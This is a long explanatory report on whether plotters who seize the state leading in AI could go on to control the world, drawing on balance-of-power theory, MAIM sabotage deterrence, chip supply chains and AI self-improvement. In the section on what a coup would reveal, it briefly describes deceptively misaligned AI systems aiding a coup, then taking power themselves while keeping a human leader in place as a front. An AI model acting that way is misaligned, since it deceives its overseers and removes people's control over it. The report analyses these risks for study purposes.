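# From national takeover to control of the world, and the chances of escaping autocracy

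## What the question asks

Small groups sometimes seize power in a country, either by force or by dismantling the checks on an office they already hold. Political scientists have long studied how this happens and how the resulting regimes end. This report asks whether such a group, in a powerful enough country, could go on to control the rest of the world, and whether anyone could then escape its rule. The question belongs partly to international relations, but much of the recent writing on it comes from people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and argue from historical cases.

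In the full sequence, a group seizes a state, the state gains control of other states, and the regime becomes impossible to remove. No state has come close to completing all three steps. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes nearly the same sequence for totalitarian rule, in which a regime emerges, dominates all or a substantial part of the world, and then entrenches itself indefinitely.

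Each link can fail by itself. In Ghana, officers who had taken power in a coup met such widespread discontent that they eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. The researcher Tom Davidson describes the case in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population, but it never came near to controlling any other country, and a foreign army drove it out. Nazi Germany overran much of Europe but collapsed twelve years after the party took power. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without controlling any other country, so a regime can last a long time at home without reaching the middle link, control of the world. The question of escape therefore applies both to a regime that controls the world and to one that holds only its own country.

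The probability of the whole sequence is the chance that a group captures a state, times the chance that it gains control of the world given that capture, times the chance that nobody can remove it given that control. If each chance is one in five, the overall probability is less than one in a hundred. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever, at below 1% over roughly the next century. It calls the calculation highly simplified, and it cites the number of unlikely steps as a reason to rank the problem somewhat below its top priorities. Treating the steps as independent would be misleading, because a group that took a country using far better AI than anyone else had would already have the thing most likely to help it abroad. Its chance of gaining control of the world could then be much higher than the record of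 past coups suggests.

### Autocracies, coups and captured states

Autocracy is rule by one person or a small group whom the population cannot remove by lawful means. 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classed about half the world's countries as autocratic and about a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators.

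A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that uses ideology, surveillance and violence to keep the whole population subservient. Many autocracies control their populations less completely, and a regime could become permanent, or "locked in", without being totalitarian. Once a regime is locked in, nobody inside or outside it can change it or its goals. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar considers whether locked-in rulers might be milder than today's autocrats. Autocrats censor and torture partly because they fear losing power, so rulers without that fear would have less reason to do either. She doesn't find this very comforting, because spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

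A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In a military coup, commanders turn the armed forces against the government and power changes hands abruptly. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, someone who already holds high office removes the checks on their own power. Typically, a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to gain more and more authority. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. It is hard to name the day the coup took place. Many of the steps in an executive coup may be lawful individually, but together they lead to the illegal overthrow of the old legal order.

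A state is captured when a small group has seized *lasting* control of its government and armed forces. Neither kind of coup necessarily achieves this. The Ghanaian officers had control and lost it. A president who has packed the courts, but whose generals would refuse an unlawful order, has not captured the state either. Autocracies can be captured as well as democracies, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report that Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar for the research institute Forethought. The report's list of the people most likely to attempt a coup with the help of AI includes heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

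### Three degrees of world control

World control is the ability of one group to decide the major policies of every country, whether by direct rule or by threats that no country can resist. Nobody has it now. Hadshar observes that even the most powerful government in the world does not make all the important decisions, and that a group that seized one institution may still be far from deciding what happens everywhere. How far depends on how much control one has in mind.

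The weakest degree is dominant influence. Other governments usually go along with the captured state because they depend on it for trade, technology or protection. Strictly speaking, this falls short of world control, because they can still refuse if they are willing to accept the consequences. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar that roughly illustrates dominant influence, the American economy has tripled by 2035 while other nations have stagnated, and a council of officials and AI executives shapes global markets and influences which countries receive AI assistance.

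A veto over every state's major decisions is much stronger. The group leaves foreign governments in place and lets them manage most of their own affairs, but it can block any policy it dislikes, especially attempts to build weapons or technology that might challenge it. The group would usually rely on compellence, which means forcing another state to act by threatening violence. 80,000 Hours suggests that a state with a large enough lead in AI might get rivals to adopt its policies, or hand over their critical systems, without fighting them.

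Under direct rule, the group appoints the governments itself and enforces its orders everywhere. There are only partial historical examples of this. The Mongol Empire at its height held about 20% of the world's land, and the British Empire about 25%.

Direct rule would mean policing some eight billion people. A veto requires only enough surveillance to notice a challenge early and enough force to crush it. That could still be enough for lock-in, because rivals who can never build up their strength can't remove the regime. Showing that nobody could administer the whole planet therefore doesn't rule out control by veto, which is the more likely form of world control.

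A totalitarian group might also gain control of the world without first taking over a country. If governments created a world body with real enforcement powers, perhaps to manage pandemics or dangerous technology, the group might take over that body from within. 80,000 Hours considers this a serious possibility and is unsure how to weigh it against the benefits of stronger international institutions.

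### Why it matters which state is captured

The consequences for the rest of the world depend heavily on the country. In a small state, the rulers can do terrible things to their own people, as happened in Cambodia, but they have little power beyond the border, and a stronger neighbour can remove them. A middle power, with a substantial army and industry but no nuclear weapons or technological lead, can threaten its region. Its neighbours can still stop it, though they may need help from allies, who may be slow to act.

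Capture of a nuclear power that trails in technology looks more likely to lead to a long-lived national autocracy than to world control. Outsiders will hesitate to invade a country with nuclear weapons, so its regime has some protection that the Khmer Rouge lacked. The weapons are much less useful for running other countries, because threatening a nuclear attack is a clumsy way to dictate another government's policies year after year, particularly if that government or its allies can strike back.

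The leading state is the country ahead of all others in the technology that matters most for power, which in this literature usually means advanced AI. Forethought names the United States as the present leader and China as a possible future one, and argues that a successful coup in the leading state could ultimately give the plotters control of the rest of the world. This argument depends on very rapid AI development giving one country extreme dominance over the others. Otherwise, the plotters would control only one great power among several. 80,000 Hours thinks even that could matter in the very long run, because a totalitarian group entrenched in a great power could oppress a large population indefinitely and influence questions such as how countries govern space. It suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape humanity's future.

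In the past, the countries most prone to coups have seldom been those whose capture would endanger the world. Davidson told AXRP that coups are most common where democracy is weak and very rare where it is strong. He thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but executive coups noticeably less well, even without AI.

### How autocracies end, and why AI entered the discussion

Autocracies have ended in four main ways:

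- Foreign force: another state, or an alliance, defeats the regime in war and removes its rulers.
- Popular revolt: so many people protest, strike or take up arms that the regime can no longer govern.
- A split among insiders: generals, ministers or party leaders turn against the ruler or against one another.
- Failed succession: the ruler dies or steps down, and whoever follows cannot hold the system together or chooses to loosen it.

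Hadshar notes that a single global hegemon would face no external threats. Foreign force therefore could not end its rule, and people living under it would have to rely on the other three ways out.

Those three all depend on people inside the country, whose power AI could weaken. Every autocrat so far has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and is at risk of losing power when enough of them refuse. Anthropic, an AI company, makes this point in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and warns that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. A ruler would then need fewer willing people, and strikes and mutinies would be much less effective. In an essay reported by Euronews (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that autocrats might use AI to "impose a totalitarian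 state from which they can't escape", where "they" refers to the citizens.

The replacement would have to be very extensive to have this effect. Forethought wrote in 2025 that the danger depends on AI much more capable than the systems of the time, including machines able to do the physical work of soldiers and labourers. The machines would also have to obey. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help as a conscientious soldier might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Such a refusal might not survive a ruler who controls how the machines are trained, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. New technology may also help a ruler's opponents, for instance by making it easier for a resistance movement to share information.

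### Three views

There are roughly three views on this question. The first is that whoever captures the leading state could go on to control the world, because a big enough lead in AI would give them what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one sufficient for complete world domination. The second is that other states would contain the captured state, since nearly all of them would have strong reasons to resist it and some would have the means. The third is that autocracy could become permanent in one country or several at once, without anyone conquering the world. The second and third views are compatible, since other states could stop an autocracy from expanding without freeing the people who live under it.

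The disagreement is about several narrower questions. Could one country's economy outgrow all the others combined? Would nuclear weapons still protect rival states from a country with much better technology, and would those states unite against it in time? How much did pressure from abroad contribute to the fall of past autocracies? Do surveillance and AI make autocracies last longer, possibly forever?

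## The view that capturing the leading state opens the way to the world

Tom Davidson briefly stated this view in April 2025, when he announced Forethought's report on coups. The report is about seizing a single country, but he wrote that similar dynamics could allow someone to take over the world. He suggested that the best way to do this might be to stage an AI-enabled coup in the United States, or in whichever country led on superhuman AI, and go on to world domination from there.

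The plan begins with capturing the state because an AI company is vulnerable without one. Its leader may have extraordinary technology, but the government can still send police to its offices, cut off its electricity or seize its computers. After a coup, the same person would command the army and the intelligence agencies and have authority over every data centre in the country. Davidson gave the idea only a few sentences. The fuller case combines Nick Bostrom's argument about technological leads with claims about how fast AI research could accelerate.

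### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom set out the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the consequences of machines surpassing people in general intelligence. Whoever had such an advantage could create what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. That authority could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. World control by the rulers of a captured state would be one of the worse kinds of singleton.

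In Bostrom's account, how quickly machines surpass human ability largely determines whether anyone gets such an advantage. If they went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would finish the transition before its nearest rival had properly started. If the transition took decades, rivals would have time to copy the leader, and several projects would probably advance together. If it took months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

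A state might also have the advantage and not use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not use them to dictate terms to the Soviet Union, and in 1946 it proposed an international authority for atomic energy, which the Soviet government rejected. The American stockpile was small, so its monopoly may not have been a decisive advantage. But Bostrom thinks human organisations might hold back even with such an advantage, partly because they are unsure of success and partly because their members distrust each other. A hundred plotters have a reason not to start if they foresee that sixty of them could push out the other forty, and that thirty-five of the sixty could then push out the remaining twenty-five.

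AI could weaken that last restraint. Forethought points out that a coup leader could eventually replace even their closest allies with loyal AI systems and would then have no fellow plotters to fear.

### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Better AI would lead to better weapons through research. According to Forethought, if AI systems in 2030 need no more computing operations than a human brain to do the same work, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. In one illustrative calculation, 1 to 10 billion copies each work about five times as many hours as a person, equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers. Each copy might also do a month or even a year of thinking in a day. A government could then put far more labour into weapons research, cyber attack and strategic planning than the whole world does now.

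The calculation depends heavily on the assumed efficiency, and new weapons need factories as well as designs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production, though the robots would first have to improve a great deal.

The most important use of all this labour might be AI research itself. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leading state is six months ahead of its closest rival. If AI capability doubles every six months in both countries, the leader always stays twice as capable. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because better systems do faster research. The leader doubles in six months, then in three, then in one and a half, so after ten and a half months it has reached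 eight times its starting level. The rival, which got to that starting level six months late, has not yet completed its first doubling. The lead is still six months on the calendar, but the leader is now more than four times as capable. (The example assumes that the rival cannot copy or steal the leader's work.)

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compared a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, when Iraq's army, one of the world's larger ones, lost within weeks and inflicted very few casualties. The comparison would hold against a nuclear power only if the leader could also find, disable or block that power's nuclear weapons.

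The Gulf War is a weaker precedent for world control than for battlefield victory. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, and he obstructed outside demands for another twelve years. A group seeking world control would have to use its military superiority to make every country obey, and keep them obeying. Aschenbrenner's side can reply that the coalition chose not to march on Baghdad, and that a ruler with cheap robot soldiers and no public to worry about might choose differently.

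### How capture could change a state's behaviour abroad

The argument so far applies to any government of the leading state, since an elected one with an overwhelming lead could also try to dominate other countries. There are several reasons to expect worse from a captured state, but they are mostly inferences about motives and constraints, because no group has ever captured a state with such a lead.

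The rulers of a captured state have already shown that they will break the law to get power. Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, regards willingness to stage a coup at home as strong evidence of willingness to stop rival countries too. In a related argument about character, Davidson (2025) wrote in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* that a person's success in taking over the world would be a sign of a "dark triad" personality, which combines narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy.

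This seems right but incomplete, since many people have seized a country and wanted nothing more. Some officers stage coups to protect their budgets or to remove a president they despise, and the Ghanaian officers eventually gave power back. The inference is stronger for someone who captures the leading state knowing what its AI could do abroad. Fear might also lead such a ruler to expand abroad, since free countries can shelter exiles, fund an opposition and build competing AI.

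Capturing the state also removes most of the domestic obstacles to conquest. An elected leader who wanted to use an AI lead for conquest would need money from the legislature and obedience from officers who might refuse, and would have to survive the courts and the next election.

Some safeguards against coups would do little to protect foreigners. Forethought's more speculative proposals include a hard rule against AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Under this rule, fully autonomous weapons could operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. That would make a coup harder, but people in other countries would still depend on whoever commanded the weapons.

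A captured state could also restrict trade more easily than an elected government. Companies in the leading state can make a lot of money by selling advanced chips and access to AI models abroad, and these sales help other countries keep up. An elected government that bans them will face complaints from the companies, their shareholders and allied governments. The rulers of a captured state could forbid the exports and accept the lost revenue. They could also end the access to the most powerful systems that Forethought recommends for officials from trusted foreign governments, and order competing AI companies at home to pool their computers in a single project. The bans would have drawbacks, because foreign sales help pay for new data centres and foreign customers who lose their supplier will try to make their own chips and models. How much a country gains by keeping its technology to itself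 is part of the argument about economic growth.

Finally, the rulers might ignore international norms, such as those against annexing territory or sabotaging another country's infrastructure in peacetime. A group that has overthrown its own constitution is unlikely to respect a treaty out of principle. But governments also observe norms because violations bring retaliation and lost trade, and a coup does not change that. A recent coup may even make foreign governments quicker to react.

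Capture could also weaken a state. New rulers often purge competent people they distrust, and AI researchers with offers from abroad may leave. The rulers might have to keep much of their military at home. These problems would matter less if AI systems had already taken over most of the research and soldiering, and proponents of the view generally assume they have.

### What a successful coup would reveal about the lead

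In the comments below Forethought's announcement of the coup report, Finnveden and another commenter discussed whether a coup by humans would make a later takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) less likely. Finnveden thought it would, partly because the coup would end the race between AI companies inside the country. The other commenter agreed that ending the domestic race would help, but called the international race "a big deal" and still expected "reckless competition".

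Finnveden replied that AI must already be very capable by the time it can enable a coup, and that if one country also had a big lead, it would probably soon be capable enough to end the international race. He added that the argument doesn't work if the race is very tight. His argument therefore assumes a big lead rather than inferring one from a successful coup. Ending the race would also fall somewhat short of world control. A group that could stop every other country from developing advanced AI could block the policy most likely to threaten it, but it might not be able to block much else.

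Finnveden was right to keep the two conditions apart, because a coup requires much less than world control does. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Foreign armies have no such reason to stand aside. The plotters need AI good enough to overcome their own country's institutions, while world control requires AI far better than anything other countries have. Forethought also believes that the risk of a coup would be serious even if several AI companies had similar capabilities. An executive coup might even succeed with AI playing little part, in which case its success would be weak evidence of the country's technological lead.

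The prospect of such coups might intensify the international race. One comment in the same discussion points out that if people can use AI to take over, the winner gets a *personal* decisive strategic advantage and the losers face complete domination. Rival governments that believed this would spend more to avoid falling behind, which would tend to keep the race close.

The people who seize the state might also not be the ones who end up controlling the world. Finnveden observed that anyone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI, since most humans would oppose the plan and could not easily help supervise the AI. Forethought accepts that a coup with deceptively misaligned systems might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. Finnveden also considered a case in which the systems keep a human leader in place for a time because this is convenient for international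 politics. The leader and foreign governments might all believe a human was in charge.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

A small lead becomes decisive only if AI research accelerates sharply. AI companies now use their own systems heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand at first, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 had agents that could write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. By 2026, code output per person was eight times its earlier level.

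There are similar signs at OpenAI. In a September 2026 post, the programmer Simon Willison reproduced a company chart of the daily cost of the median researcher's coding agents. The cost rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

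All these figures measure activity, and a company can write eight times as much code without improving its models eight times as fast. The Decoder reported a more direct test by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. It estimated very roughly that each further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the record version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 of computing each, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the starting point was already highly optimised, and a single contest is weak evidence about research in general.

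In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how strong the effect would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, and may make it harder if the easy ideas have gone. They also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the search. The economists describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself when

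s + (a × b) > 1

Here *s* is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the amount of new improvement per year, *b* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability, and *a* is the effect of capability on the amount of new improvement per year. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is yearly improvement divided by efficiency, so it stays the same if both are 1% higher. With invented values of 0.4 for *s* and 0.5 for *a × b*, *s* + *a × b* is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If *a × b* rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

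In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. Past estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1. An explosion therefore depends on the feedback loop through AI capability.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable AI models are. They calculated that each one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to research that is about 2.4 times as productive, and a 15% gain to about four times. They concluded that AI was probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026, but that the gain per point had been growing and might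 soon pass the threshold.

The gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring given how uncertain both numbers are. In a July note about the paper published by METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They were not persuaded that any likely bottleneck would stop an acceleration, and said they could not rule out a rapid, extended one.

Research may also be accelerating even if it falls short of the threshold, because the calculation holds staff and computing power fixed, while companies keep adding both. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could slow deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met. The rulers of a captured state could remove many of those restrictions.

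The more serious doubt may be whether faster AI research would produce better weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. AI could improve very quickly at AI research and much more slowly at everything else. A shortage of data is one likely reason. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts most real-world tasks with games, where a system can practise at enormous speed. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. Sceptics argue that AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most jobs, and that simulations won't solve this because nobody can tell whether success in them would transfer to the real world. Drone designers can get quick feedback, but much of warfare seems to have the same problem, because no one can practise a war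 between great powers.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that shortages of data would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing one. It considers the objection that AI would need millions of worked examples from every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Davidson, whom Transformer counts among the optimists, expects AI to learn from much less data fairly soon, since humans already do. Even a delay could matter a great deal, because rivals could use the extra time to catch up.

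None of this evidence measures how far one country's AI is ahead of another's. If AI research began to accelerate itself in the United States and China at about the same time, neither would necessarily gain a decisive lead. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without these figures from both countries, outsiders can only guess whether one is pulling ahead.

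### Where the argument does not apply

The view does not apply to states far from the frontier of AI, because capturing one would give plotters no technology that the great powers lack. A country that makes an essential component for advanced chips is a partial exception, since its rulers could delay everyone else's progress. That would give them bargaining power, though probably not for long, but not the most advanced AI.

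Even rulers who capture the leading state need a large lead in AI that lasts long enough for them to secure their own country and build whatever they plan to use abroad. If they are only a few weeks ahead, they will face other governments that have nearly the same AI and have just watched them overthrow their own government.

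## The view that other states would contain a captured state

A group that captured the leading state would still face nearly two hundred other governments. A few of them have nuclear weapons, and several control parts of the industry on which advanced AI depends. People who expect containment need to show only that enough governments would hold out to stop one group from deciding everyone's major policies, not that they could defeat the leading state or free its people. Holding out is much easier than conquest, because the group has to subdue every capable rival and fails if even one stays independent.

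### Why threatened states arm and ally

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known version of balance-of-power theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed that states want at least to survive and that no higher authority protects them. A state that becomes much stronger than the rest is then dangerous whatever its leaders promise, because nobody can make them keep their word. Other states respond by balancing, which means acting to stop another state from becoming dominant. They build up their own economies and armed forces or form alliances.

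Waltz contrasted competition between states with a contest to lead a political party. When one candidate looks likely to win, the others' supporters tend to join the winner, since they lose little and might get a job. States have far more to fear from a winner, so Waltz expected them to join the weaker side if they were free to choose. Ideology matters little in this theory, which fits Britain's alliance with the Soviet Union in 1941.

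The period after 1991 fits Waltz's theory poorly. The United States was by far the strongest country, yet few states allied against it and many remained its allies. A likely reason is that states balance against threats rather than power alone, as Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that they judge a threat by a country's total strength, nearness, ability to attack and apparent intentions. A coup would change the apparent intentions overnight. It could therefore provoke resistance that decades of American superiority did not, and this may be the best reason to expect other states to contain a captured state in particular. A gradual executive coup would cause less alarm, since foreign governments would have no obvious moment to change their policy.

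The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a coalition with half of the rest would outproduce it, unless the American economy had already pulled far ahead. But coalitions are hard to organise, because each member would like the others to carry the burden. Waltz expected a balance to form eventually, but a group with rapidly improving AI might need only a year or two to pull far ahead.

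### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Sabotage could work faster than an alliance, and a single country could do it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could devastate the other even after a first strike.

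They argue that a government has two reasons to fear a rival that is close to building superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, or it might keep control and use the system to dominate everyone else. Either could be fatal, so the government would rather disable the project than wait. If the rival's leaders know this, they have much less reason to try for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to start with the least visible methods and escalate if these fail:

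1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a model's training. Their precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

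A state would find it hard to protect itself. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still compromise it, and rivals could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that a project is in danger if even one rival considers it an unacceptable risk, so rivals don't have to agree with one another.

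The argument applies to any government that seeks dominance, but the rulers of a captured state might be especially vulnerable. If they had replaced soldiers and officials with AI, they would need working data centres to stay in power, so an attack on the data centres could make them lose control of their own country. That would give them a strong reason not to provoke their rivals, but they might also retaliate very violently if attacked.

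### Would the threat work?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out several conditions that a deterrent threat depends on. Governments need a red line that they have clearly communicated and can monitor, such as a ban on training a model above a certain level of hacking ability. They also need to be able to carry out the threat, and the other side has to believe they would.

Monitoring may be the hardest of these. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that AI systems could carry these out and report only whether a site was breaking the rules. They call this speculative. An elected government might accept such inspections, but a group planning to dominate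 other countries would have strong reasons to refuse or cheat.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that a project's security has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing its models, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage it. This is a narrow range, and the rulers of a captured state would try to tighten security beyond it.

The red lines are also vague. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, as nuclear rivals did, so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. But they call defining the thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning it has no purely technical solution. If leaders don't know which projects would trigger an attack, they can easily persuade themselves that theirs won't.

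Another difficulty, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, is that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can.) Covert sabotage makes this worse, because training runs are unpredictable enough that the victims may blame the damage on bad luck, which protects the saboteur but deters nobody. They may also blame an ordinary failure on a foreign government that did nothing.

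Sabotage might also provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. *Against racing to AGI* notes this danger but accepts that an unrestrained race to AGI would also make escalation more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by relying on cyberattacks and building data centres far from cities. These measures would probably save lives in an attack, but it would still be uncertain how a nuclear power would respond to missiles landing on its territory.

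Finally, the arrangement may not last. As chips and algorithms improve, developers may need fewer computers to build equally dangerous systems, which would give saboteurs fewer large targets. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They don't intend the standoff to continue for decades, and they expect governments to use the time to find ways to verify what the others are doing.

Timing is a bigger problem for MAIM when a state has been captured. Sabotage works best on an unfinished project, but a group that has seized a country with the help of AI already has a very capable system and can store copies of it in many places. Rivals would then have to attack the data centres that run the system, which is much closer to open war than spoiling a training run. To prevent this, rivals would have to act earlier, perhaps against an elected government or a private company, before they knew there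 would be a coup.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Other countries could also restrict the supply of advanced chips, which no country makes entirely by itself. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC uses lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML has been their only commercial supplier. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment.

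If Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea cut off a captured United States, its existing data centres would keep running. The rulers would find it harder to replace worn-out chips or build new data centres, and their factories would run short of spare parts and foreign engineers. But this pressure would build up over years, so it would do little to stop a group that already had enough chips for what it planned to do in the next few months.

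The United States and the foreign chip industry depend on each other. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in the United States, and chip factories in other countries rely heavily on American equipment. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, where new rulers could seize the factory, but they would still need foreign supplies to run it.

There are few estimates of how long a great power would need to replace what it buys from others. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. Bessent has an interest in saying so, because his government restricts chip sales to China and wants to show that the restrictions work. China can also still buy some foreign chips, and a government facing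 a complete embargo might spend far more and move faster, particularly if AI could do much of the engineering. Bessent's estimate does not cover how long the United States would need if it lost Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

The supplier countries now mostly use their position in cooperation with the United States. In November 2026, the American government and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. The partners agreed to set up working groups on supply chains and security. After a coup in Washington, officials from these countries would already have contacts for coordinating an embargo, but they would have to cut off a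 country they had spent years building supply chains around.

### Why better technology has not always brought control

Even if deterrence and embargoes both failed, a captured state with far better weapons than anyone else might still be unable to make other countries obey. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave Vietnam and Afghanistan as examples. He said the United States had clear technological superiority over its opponents in both countries, but lost to them after trying for many years to impose its political preferences.

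Vietnam is the better example of an attempt to control a state by threats. From 1965 to 1968 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam, partly to make its government stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but the government did not stop. It cared more about the outcome than the Americans did, accepted enormous losses and received weapons from China and the Soviet Union. American leaders also chose not to invade the North, largely because they feared that China would enter the war. Outside powers therefore limited how the United States could use its superiority, much as the containment view predicts.

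In Afghanistan, American forces and their local allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001. The United States then spent twenty years trying to build a government that could survive without American troops. That government collapsed in August 2021, before the last of the troops had left. Foreign soldiers could destroy almost anything they could find, but they often didn't know who was working for the Taliban, and many Afghans who did know wouldn't tell them.

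A dictator with very advanced AI might not have these difficulties. Cheap surveillance could identify opponents without informants, and robot soldiers could stay for decades and use more violence than American voters would have accepted. But violence alone may not be enough. The Soviet government did not answer to voters and fought a brutal war in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989, yet it still withdrew, partly because the United States and Pakistan were arming the resistance.

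The two wars are stronger evidence against direct rule of the whole world than against a veto. To block rival AI projects, a group might only have to watch a few hundred large data centres and chip factories, and bomb any that broke its rules. However, a nuclear-armed state with second-strike capability can threaten devastating retaliation for such an attack.

### What governments had done by late 2026

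Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, which the American government calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks were due to begin by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Another expected the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

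Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

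Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told reporters afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. Such a rule might prevent an accidental war, but it would not restrain the human rulers of a captured state, because a dictator who orders an attack would comply with it.

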